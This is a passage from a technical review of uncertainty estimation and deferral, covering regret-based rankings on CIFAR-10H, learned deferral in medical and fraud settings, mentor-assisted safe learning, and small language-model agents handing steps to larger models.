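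The critics had considered this possibility and estimated that the structure of ImageNet makes a correlation of up to 0.45 unavoidable. This is partly because ambiguous images are rare in the training data, which raises the models' epistemic uncertainty about them. However, the critics calculated that figure from the models' estimates of epistemic uncertainty, and errors in estimates tend to pull a correlation toward zero, so the true figure could be higher. A strong correlation between the estimates is therefore not enough to show that the split has failed.

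The practical consequence for deferral is much the same whoever is right. If randomness and ignorance nearly always rise together, ranking cases by either, by their sum or by a weighted mixture sends mostly the same cases to the expert.

### Regret measured against human labels

Researchers can also use repeated labels to test the argument that deferral to a well-informed expert should depend on regret. Paplhám and colleagues used the human label shares to calculate how much higher the expected loss of each network's prediction was than that of a predictor that used those shares.

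The result depends on the loss function. Suppose 90 percent of people label an image "cat" and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.55. Under logarithmic loss, the regret is the sum over classes of

*p* × log₂(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is the human share and *q* is the network's probability. This comes to 0.42 bits. Under squared error summed over both classes, the regret is 0.245. Under 0/1 loss, it is zero, because "cat" is still the best answer. An expert could improve the network's probability but not its choice.

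The researchers then measured how well each method's uncertainty scores ordered the images by regret. They used the same rescaling as for ordinary selective prediction, so a score of 0 means the best possible ordering and 1 means a random one. The table compares scores computed from the same outputs. SWAG saves copies of a network during extra training and samples new networks from a distribution fitted to those copies. The Monte Carlo dropout network switches off a tenth of its units at random.

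| Score used to order images by regret | Deep ensemble | BatchEnsemble | Monte Carlo dropout | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Logarithmic loss* | | | | |
| Mutual information | 0.478 | 0.457 | 0.540 | 0.246 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.450 | 0.441 | 0.501 | 0.216 |
| *Squared loss* | | | | |
| Ensemble variance | 0.163 | 0.147 | 0.214 | 0.145 |
| Label variance | 0.151 | 0.145 | 0.201 | 0.113 |
| *0/1 loss* | | | | |
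| Expected 0/1 regret | 0.347 | 0.353 | 0.868 | 0.173 |
| Top-class probability | 0.066 | 0.081 | 0.100 | 0.113 |

The first-order score gave the better ordering in 28 of 30 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in one. The comparisons covered all ten methods that make several predictions per image, each with three loss functions. This is the most direct evidence so far against using a purely epistemic score, because such a score is supposed to estimate regret.

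Expected regret fails under 0/1 loss because Monte Carlo dropout's predictions for an image nearly always favour the same class. The expected regret is then zero for most images, so those images are ranked by chance. The ensemble's members agree less often, but they too can be wrong together. Top-class probability still varies when the members agree, and when it is low, people would often reject the answer.

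Shared overconfidence probably explains much of the rest. The networks trained on one label per image, so nothing in training showed them which images people disagree about. Suppose people split evenly between "cat" and "dog", but every network gives "cat" a probability of 0.95. The regret is 1.2 bits and the mutual information is zero. The predictive entropy is only 0.29 bits, which is far too low, but it still ranks this image as more uncertain than one on which every network is 99.9 percent sure.

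These results support only limited conclusions. Predictive entropy includes mutual information, the measure of disagreement, so the comparison shows that dropping the rest of the entropy does harm, not that disagreement is worthless. The dataset also favours total uncertainty. About 69 percent of the networks' true expected loss was regret, and ranking the images by either quantity gave nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.99), so a good measure of total uncertainty would almost certainly be a good measure of regret too.

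Human label shares are also only estimates of the true probabilities. The regret covers the whole gap between the network and the ideal predictor, including the part caused by design limits that more data would not remove. This is an advantage for deferral, because an expert who knows the answer is useful whatever causes the gap.

### Rankings that change with the task

Paplhám and colleagues repeated the study on eight smaller image collections, including microscope slides, plankton and farm animals, and on APPA-REAL, in which people guessed the ages of faces. They ranked all the methods by how well their epistemic scores ordered regret, and measured how this ranking correlated with the rankings from other common tests. A correlation of 1 means that two tests ranked the methods identically.

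| Test compared with the regret ranking | CIFAR-10H | Smaller collections (median) | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Detecting similar unfamiliar images | 0.18 | n/a | 0.64 |
| Detecting very different images | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |

The low figures are mostly not due to chance variation between training runs. On CIFAR-10H, the regret rankings from different runs correlated at 0.93. The median for the smaller collections excludes three where the runs disagreed too much for the ranking to be meaningful.

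A method that is good at detecting unfamiliar images can therefore be a bad guide to deferral. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) is the clearest example. It scores an image by how densely the training data cluster around the network's internal summary of it. On the smaller collections, with networks trained on the human label shares, DDU was the best of 15 methods at detection, with a mean AUROC of 0.921, but fourteenth at ordering regret, with a score of 0.949, barely better than chance. The deep ensemble was worse at detection, with an AUROC of 0.790, but had a better regret score of 0.513.

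Hofman and colleagues recommend DDU to engineers who need good performance across several tasks but can use only one network. They based this advice on tests that did not include regret. DDU's results were also much better on CIFAR-10H, where it had the best ordering of all 14 methods under 0/1 loss. An engineer would therefore need to check it on her own data.

Even the choice of loss can change how methods rank. Sensoy's network had the best ordering on CIFAR-10H under logarithmic loss but the second worst under squared loss. Across all 14 methods, the rankings under the two losses had a correlation of only 0.42. A claim that one method estimates epistemic uncertainty best is incomplete unless it specifies the loss and the decision the estimate is meant to support.

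### When risk and regret differ

A second-order score is most likely to help when total risk and regret rank cases differently. Suppose people split evenly between "cat" and "dog" for one image, and the network also gives each label a probability of 0.5. Its expected logarithmic loss is 1 bit and its regret is zero. For a second image, everyone agrees on "cat", but the network gives that label a probability of only 0.55. Its expected loss is 0.86 bits, all of it regret. A rule based on total risk would reject the first image before the second, even though an expert could help only with the second.

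Such cases become more common when training teaches a network how much people disagree. On the smaller collections, training on the human label shares instead of one label per image cut regret's median share of the true loss from 59 to 37 percent and lowered the correlation between true loss and regret from 0.95 to 0.76. On Treeversity#6, a collection of tree photographs, the methods that did best at selective prediction were no longer the best at ordering regret, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.25.

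According to the theorem described earlier, operators who care about both aleatoric uncertainty and regret should use a weighted sum of the two. To see how useful real estimates would be, Paplhám and colleagues allowed any weights when combining each method's two estimates. They measured how far the best combinations fell short of the ideal trade-offs between the share of cases answered, the average loss and the average regret, on a scale where 0 is ideal and 1 is random.

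For the deep ensemble on CIFAR-10H, the shortfall was 0.262 with the best weights and 0.269 with predictive entropy alone. The median improvement over each method's best single score was 6 percent under logarithmic loss and 2 percent under squared loss. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the weights using the test images.

The improvement was larger for DDU, at 17 percent. Its epistemic score comes from the density of the training data instead of the spread between predictions, so it may add information that entropy lacks. Combining density with entropy is therefore more promising than density's poor results alone would suggest.

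Separate estimates had more potential to help on Treeversity#6 and a collection of pig photographs, where true loss and regret clearly differ. The median improvements were still only 9 and 4 percent, and the methods fell far short of the ideal, by 0.28 and 0.40. Better estimates of regret could therefore be valuable on such data, but current methods don't provide them.

A weighted sum also restricts how two scores can be combined. When a model fails Hoarau's test of epistemic calibration, a learned correction might use the spread better than any threshold on a sum. Testing this would require fitting one correction with the mean alone and another with the mean and the spread, then comparing them on new images. The test should start with a network that already gives a good averaged prediction, because any remaining improvement would then have to come from the spread.

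## Deferral to people, mentors and stronger models

The benchmarks so far measure a system's performance on the cases it keeps. In practice, a person or another model decides the cases it defers, so the result also depends on the skill and cost of whoever or whatever takes over. A hospital that sends a tenth of its scans to a specialist cares about the accuracy of all its diagnoses. If the specialist misreads the same scans as the model, sending them achieves little, however well the model's score predicts the model's errors.

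### Training a network to defer

A system doesn't have to compare an uncertainty score with a threshold. In learned deferral, training teaches the network when to hand over. The simplest version adds "defer" to the list of classes. If the network gives the correct class a probability of *q* and "defer" a probability of *d*, its loss on that example is

−α log *q* − (1 − α) log (*q* + *d*).

The first term is low only if the network favours the correct class, but the second is just as low if the network favours deferral. A smaller α therefore encourages deferral.

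With two classes, a network that minimized this loss perfectly would decide whether to defer using only the true probability of each class. If α is 0.25, it would defer when the more likely class has a probability below 0.7. If α is one-third or more, it would never defer. This is a form of Chow's rule, so the training pushes the network toward a first-order rule. The loss also does not account for the successor's skill, although other versions of learned deferral estimate it.

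Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, tested this loss on about 101,000 photographs of the retina, 3 percent of which showed glaucoma. They also tested a two-stage method, in which a second network takes an ensemble's probabilities and entropies as input and either answers or defers. They compared both with five uncertainty scores. One was first-order and depended only on how close a single network's probability was to one half. The other four were second-order, and each was the variance of ten predictions from one of four methods. These were a deep ensemble, SWAG, Monte Carlo dropout and a Bayesian neural network, which learns a distribution over its weights and draws new weights for each prediction.

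The measure was balanced accuracy on the images each system kept, which averages the accuracy on eyes with glaucoma and the accuracy on healthy eyes. Both learned methods deferred the right images at first, but one did worse after deferring about 15 percent of images and the other after about 40 percent. Small changes in the cost setting also produced large jumps in how many images they deferred. One possible reason, based on the formula above, is that lowering α from one-third to one-quarter raises the confidence the network needs from 50 to 70 percent. Changing the setting requires retraining, whereas an operator can move a threshold at any time.

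The single network's score, SWAG and the Bayesian network all improved as they deferred more, while Monte Carlo dropout got steadily worse. Wundram and Baumgartner then blurred the test images or added noise to them. Blur made little difference, but with noise only SWAG and the Bayesian network still improved with more deferral. Those two give second-order scores and the single network's score is first-order, so the result is some evidence for second-order signals under data shift.

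This evidence is weak because each score came from a different network. Before any deferral, SWAG's network detected 70.5 percent of glaucoma cases and the ordinary network detected 53.2 percent. A first-order score on SWAG's averaged prediction might have performed just as well, but nobody tried it. Variance from the deep ensemble and from dropout also failed under noise, so variance alone was not enough. The Bayesian network's variances were so small that useful thresholds differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place. No model classified well enough to make deferral worth testing on real photographs from a camera that was absent from the training data.

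The two-stage method's classifier was right about only 44 percent of glaucoma images, compared with 98 percent of healthy ones, so it mainly needed help with glaucoma. The method deferred mostly glaucoma images, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Wundram and Baumgartner treat this as an unwanted shortcut, but their study had no expert to answer the deferred images, so it couldn't measure how many more cases deferral would find. Suppose a classifier would detect 50 of 100 glaucoma cases, and it defers 40 of them, including 22 it would have detected. It detects 28 of the 60 it keeps, so its measured accuracy falls from 50 percent to 47 percent. A perfect specialist would detect all 40 deferred cases, and the clinic would find 68 cases instead of 50.

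*Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2021) had earlier tested learned deferral on detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. With uncertainty information, the algorithm deferred 36 percent of patients, compared with 69 percent without it, at the same F1 score of 0.96. This shows that a learned rule can use uncertainty information, but the comparison doesn't separate entropy from disagreement.

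Uncertainty can also apply to the deferral decision itself. In *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, Fang and Nalisnick (2026) let the component that makes this decision return both "defer" and "answer" when it is uncertain. They report safer decisions on tasks ranging from image classification to hate speech detection.

### Switching policies when the data change

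A more ambitious kind of learned deferral estimates how likely the model and each available expert are to be right, and gives the case to the one with the highest estimate. These estimates come from past cases, so they can be badly wrong for a case unlike any of those. Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* that a system should use epistemic uncertainty to change its deferral policy for such cases. Pearson's earlier thesis of the same title (2024) describes two ways to do this in detail.

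The first is a switch. For each class, the system estimates how densely the training examples cluster around the new case and compares that density with a cut-off that most held-out examples of the class exceed. A case that falls below every cut-off resembles no known class, so the system ignores its estimates for that case and sends it to the expert with the best average record. All other cases go through ordinary learned deferral.

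The second method gradually lowers the model's confidence by multiplying its raw scores by the density, scaled from 0 to 1. If the raw scores are 2 for fraud and 0 for no fraud, the model gives fraud a probability of 0.88 in familiar cases, where the density is 1, and 0.55 where the density is 0.1. The method also moves its estimate of each expert's accuracy toward her past average. An expert who has been right 75 percent of the time would then look like a better choice than the model.

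Pearson tested both on about 29,000 bank account applications that an alert model had flagged as suspicious. Of these, 12 percent were fraudulent. He added noise to a fifth of the test cases to imitate a change in the data. Five simulated experts handled 40 percent of the cases. The penalty was 1 for missing a fraud and 0.056 for rejecting an honest applicant. The table shows the average penalty per 100 cases.

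| Noise in the altered cases | Density switch | Gradual method | Learned deferral | Density alone | Random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical features only | 5.06 | 4.93 | 5.07 | 5.36 | 5.25 |
| Categorical features only | 4.81 | 4.80 | 5.07 | 5.23 | 5.31 |
| All features, low | 5.18 | 5.17 | 5.55 | 5.39 | 5.70 |
| All features, medium | 5.25 | 5.41 | 5.84 | 5.71 | 6.04 |
| All features, high | 4.83 | 5.48 | 5.89 | 5.75 | 6.08 |

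The switch cut the cost of learned deferral by 18 percent under high noise but by almost nothing when only numerical features changed. Deferring based on density alone, without estimating who is likely to be right, did worse than learned deferral when the change was narrow and better when it was broad. A wider set of trials showed the same pattern; at the higher deferral rates, learned deferral did better in about 94 percent of the milder settings, and density alone did better in about 78 percent of the settings with medium or high noise.

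This is the best support so far for adding an epistemic signal to a first-order policy, because the switch and the baseline use the same learned deferral on familiar cases. Density describes the input rather than a spread of predictions, so it is not strictly second-order. Pearson didn't test ensemble variance or entropy as the switch, so a simpler signal might have worked too. The gain also depends on experts remaining better than the model on altered cases. The simulated experts did, but a garbled application may also confuse a real fraud analyst.

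### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

Most learning algorithms with formal guarantees work by eventually trying everything. A bank can absorb a few wrong decisions and learn from them, but an agent that controls a vehicle may not get a second chance. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with an agent that has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell in advance which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good result in this case without outside help.

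In their setting, a mentor provides that help. At each step the agent observes its situation and may ask what the mentor would do, seeing the answer before it acts. Nobody resets the agent after a disaster, and it may never meet exactly the same situation twice. "Regret" here means the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point minus the agent's total.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, an algorithm can keep both its regret and its number of questions growing more slowly than the number of steps. The agent's average reward therefore approaches the mentor's while the agent asks less and less often. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the agent will do better than the mentor.

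The trigger is unfamiliarity, measured as the distance between the present situation and past ones. The agent mostly follows an algorithm that would be good enough if every mistake were recoverable, and asks for help when the present situation is far from any it has seen. A vehicle that has seen its mentor drive on roads at 5 and 8 degrees could rely on that experience at 6 degrees, but should ask at −10. This signal is neither first-order nor second-order because it involves no predicted probabilities, so an agent that is confidently wrong about icy roads would still ask.

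That advantage depends on a measure of distance under which nearby situations call for similar actions. Plaut and colleagues assume such a measure. For images or text, an engineer would have to build one, and the benchmarks showed that scores that detect unfamiliar inputs well can still predict errors poorly.

The guarantee also weakens quickly as situations become more complex. With *n* dimensions, the bound on total regret after *T* steps grows roughly as

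*T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)).

To halve the average regret per step that this bound allows, an agent needs 16 times as many steps in one dimension and about four million times as many in ten. An agent may learn much faster than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) instead uses expected reward as the trigger. The agent keeps a weighted collection of models of its environment and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts by believing that rewards as low as −*L* are possible, where *L* is large. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. If the expected average of its future rewards under its best plan falls to −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action.

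Suppose *L* is 100. Most of the agent's models predict that its plan will earn about 1 per step, and the rest predict −100 from now on. The average reaches −1 when the models predicting −100 have about 2 percent of the weight. If *L* is 1,000, 0.2 percent is enough. In familiar situations, experience has reduced the weight of such models. In a new situation, models that made the same predictions in the past can make different ones about what comes next, and disaster becomes plausible again.

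The weights on the models are second-order information, but the trigger uses only the average, as Kyburg's argument recommends. It has no separate measure of spread, and disagreement changes the decision because the possible loss is enormous. Like any rule based on an average, the trigger gives the same result for a well-understood 2 percent chance of disaster as for a 2 percent weight on models that predict certain disaster.

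The agent also hands control to its mentors at random so that it can learn from them. It starts a stretch of mentor control at step *t* with probability *t*^(−1/3), and the stretches slowly lengthen. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually matches or beats its best mentor at almost every step, and that the share of steps mentors control goes to zero. But this can take a long time. If the agent looks about 100 steps ahead, this schedule gives mentors control of roughly 70 percent of the steps around step one million and still about a quarter around step one billion.

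Their safety result is that the agent's own planning will not cause a simple kind of event that no mentor has caused before. "Simple" means a short computer program could recognize the event. The guarantee does not cover harms that take a long description or anything a mentor has already done. The idealized agent behind these results considers every computable environment, which no real computer could do.

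### Passing single actions to a larger model

Language-model agents can usually defer to a larger model, which costs less than a human mentor. In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a small model writes out its reasoning and then chooses an action. If its uncertainty about the action is above a threshold, a large model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead. The small model then resumes at the next step.

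The main signal is perplexity, computed as the average of −log *p* over the action's tokens, where *p* is each token's probability. A two-token action with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.40. The signal comes from one model's predictive distribution, so it is first-order.

They tested the method on 400 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, with a limit of 50 steps per task. The large model took about 15 percent of the steps.

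| | Success rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| Qwen3-80B, deferring at random to GPT-5.2 | 77.0% | $14.15 |
| Qwen3-80B, deferring by perplexity to GPT-5.2 | 80.8% | $16.25 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | $45.21 |

Deferral by perplexity matched the large model for about a third of the price. Its 2.5-point lead over GPT-5.2 is within the margin of error. But random deferral, with almost the same number of calls, achieved about 70 percent of perplexity's improvement over the small model. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a better model take some of the steps, and less from choosing which ones. Perplexity's 3.8-point advantage over random deferral is not conclusive on its own, although Piatrashyn and colleagues' results for their other pairs of models also favored perplexity.

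In MiniGrid, where the agent has to find a key and unlock a door, deferral by perplexity raised the same small model's success rate from 85.5 to 95.0 percent. Random deferral reached 93.0 percent. GPT-5.2 alone reached 99.0 percent, so the small model's remaining mistakes still lowered the success rate.

Before choosing perplexity, the researchers compared 15 scores on 2,411 steps that GPT-5.2 had labelled as good or bad. The average entropy of the action's tokens did best, with an AUROC of 0.710, followed by perplexity at 0.684. Semantic entropy had 0.665. But perplexity gave the best results when the agents deferred, and in MiniGrid token entropy did no better than random deferral with GPT-5.2. Predicting which steps a judge will call bad is evidently a different task from finding the steps where a handover changes the outcome. All 15 scores came from a single model, including those that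 measured how much its samples varied, so the comparison did not test disagreement between models.

A long chain of reasoning can weaken the trigger. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) found in *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* that a small model may settle on a bad action early and become more confident in that action as it keeps reasoning. Its perplexity then falls below the threshold, and the agent no longer defers. To prevent this, they monitor the model's internal activations, stop its reasoning once the intended action has stabilized, and compute perplexity at that point.

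They also set the stopping rule and the deferral threshold together, using complete practice runs. If future tasks resemble the practice ones, the agent has at least a 90 percent chance of meeting both a minimum success rate and a maximum deferral rate. The method used 43 to 65 percent less reasoning than methods that only defer, on question answering, programming and a household robot task. The deferral limit was a generous 70 percent, and the signal is again first-order.

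### Handing over in the middle of an answer

A model can also defer before finishing an answer. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats this as an optimal stopping problem, in which each further token carries a small penalty and provides some evidence about whether the answer will be right. The small model keeps a running estimate *B* of its chance of success. After each token, the system adjusts *B* according to how much more often such a token appears in successful answers than in failed ones.

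Suppose a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, a call to the large model counts as a loss of 0.15, and the large model is right 90 percent of the time. Handing over then has an expected loss of 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25, so once the small model has finished, it should hand over if *B* is below 0.75.

Earlier in the answer, the system can hand over, finish the answer, or generate one more token and then decide again. A short-sighted rule considers only the first two choices. If 39 tokens remain and each carries a penalty of 0.002, finishing adds 0.078, so this rule hands over when *B* is below 0.828. A model that starts with a 60 percent chance of success would usually hand over at once. The best rule, found by working backwards from the last token, also considers the third choice. In this example, it waits to hand over until *B* has fallen somewhere below 0.08, and applies the limit of 0.75 only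 at the end.

In Shaikh's simulation, the short-sighted rule handed over 68 percent of questions and reached 93.4 percent accuracy at an average cost of 0.129, excluding the cost of errors. The best rule handed over 40 percent and reached 96.0 percent at a cost of 0.111. Always finishing the answer before deciding gave about the same accuracy but cost 0.140.

The simulated large model was equally reliable on every question, but real small and large models fail on many of the same questions. Shaikh also ran two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder on 257 programming problems, and the small one failed on 97. The large one solved only 54 of those, so deferring the other 43 would waste money. Even an uncertainty score that perfectly predicted the small model's failures would not show which ones the large model could fix.

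| | Accuracy | Tokens, relative to the small model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 62.3% | 1.00 |
| Finish, then decide | 75.0% | 1.41 |
| Hand over in mid-answer | 74.7% | 0.98 |
| Large model alone | 80.9% | not reported |

The mid-answer rule handed over 37 percent of the problems, on average 29 percent of the way through. Handing over a random 37 percent would have given an expected accuracy of about 69 percent, so the signal added five to six points. The token counts understate the method's compute because they count tokens from both models equally, even though the small model has less than a quarter as many parameters as the large one. The comparison between the two deferral rules is fairer, though a random rule or a router that chose a model in advance would have been a useful addition. This experiment used a constant threshold, so it didn't test the optimal stopping rule.

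Here *B* came from running averages of token entropy, token probability and the gap between the two most likely tokens. All three are first-order signals, which can't detect an answer that is wrong but fluent and confident. When Shaikh made 30 percent of the simulated failures look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 percent. The system needed more help but handed over fewer questions (37 percent instead of 47).

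Shaikh suggests addressing confident errors by checking whether several models agree. That would be a second-order trigger, and it could help when the models don't share the mistake. Neither this experiment nor those with ReDAct and its successor compared such a trigger with entropy on the same agent, so they don't show whether using disagreement would improve an agent's decisions to defer.

### Calibrated steps and uncalibrated tasks

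An agent's task may take dozens of steps, and a confidence threshold on each step doesn't control how often the whole task succeeds. Suppose a task has ten steps that must all go right, the agent is 90 percent confident at each, and each does go right in 90 percent of tasks. The agent is perfectly calibrated, but it completes about 35 percent of its tasks if the errors are independent, 90 percent if they all fall in the same tenth of tasks, and none if each step fails in a different tenth.

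*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* makes this point formally and reports that errors in real agent runs are linked from step to step. Multiplying the confidence of each step assumes independence, so it will usually give the wrong answer. The survey proposes measuring calibration at several checkpoints along a run, by comparing the agent's confidence at each point with how often such runs succeed.

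Averaging across checkpoints can hide overconfidence at the late ones. Suppose an agent is always 70 percent confident, but runs that reach its early checkpoints succeed 80 percent of the time and runs that reach its late checkpoints succeed 60 percent of the time. Its average confidence matches the average success rate, even though it is overconfident at the late checkpoints, where recognizing trouble matters most. Tests on four models with up to 50 steps showed this pattern.

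In the same tests, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. The step number is a useful predictor because easy tasks tend to end early, so an agent still working at step 45 of 50 has probably gone wrong, whatever confidence it reports.

A useful control for ReDAct would be a rule that calls the large model after a certain step, without measuring uncertainty. In ALFWorld, perplexity-based deferral sent mostly late steps to the large model, because the small model became more uncertain as it went further off track. Random deferral spread its calls evenly. Some of perplexity's advantage might therefore come from the timing of its calls, and the step-based rule might capture that part.

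### Deferring before the agent commits itself

A more basic weakness of late deferral is that the successor inherits whatever the agent has already done. Suppose an agent is about to delete some files. It has a 60 percent chance of completing the task alone, while a larger model taking over now would have a 90 percent chance. If the agent deletes the wrong files, its chance falls to 10 percent and the larger model's to 20 percent.

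Deferring is worth 0.3 before the deletion and 0.1 after it, so at a fee of 0.15 it is worthwhile only before. A trigger based on the chance of failure would favor deferring after the deletion, when failure is much more likely. The survey of language-model agents recommends basing the decision on how much an intervention would change the outcome, which it calls the intervention advantage, instead of on how likely the run is to fail. This is the regret-based reason for deferring to a better-informed expert, with the added point that the expert's advantage can be lost if the agent waits too long.

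Deferring early is also difficult, because the agent has less evidence to go on. In Shaikh's programming test, the running estimate had an AUROC of 0.51 at the start of an answer, barely better than chance, and 0.76 at the end. Waiting did no harm there because nobody runs a half-written program. An agent that acts on the world can often get the same benefit by reasoning first and checking its uncertainty just before it acts, while the situation is still intact, as ReDAct does. The check is most valuable before actions that the agent can't undo, so it would make sense to set a lower threshold for deleting a file than for opening one, but ReDAct uses the same threshold for both.

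Disagreement between world models could in principle warn an agent even earlier, while it is still planning, but Vakalis's results suggest that these warnings are unreliable for unfamiliar actions.

*Risk-Controlled Commitment in Instruction-Following Agents* studies agents in a simple grid world that receive normal, ambiguous, conflicting or invalid instructions. Before acting, the agent has to decide whether to accept its reading of the instruction, abstain, or spend more computation. If it accepts a wrong reading, it may carry out every step correctly and with low token entropy, so a trigger based only on individual actions would never hand the task back to the user.
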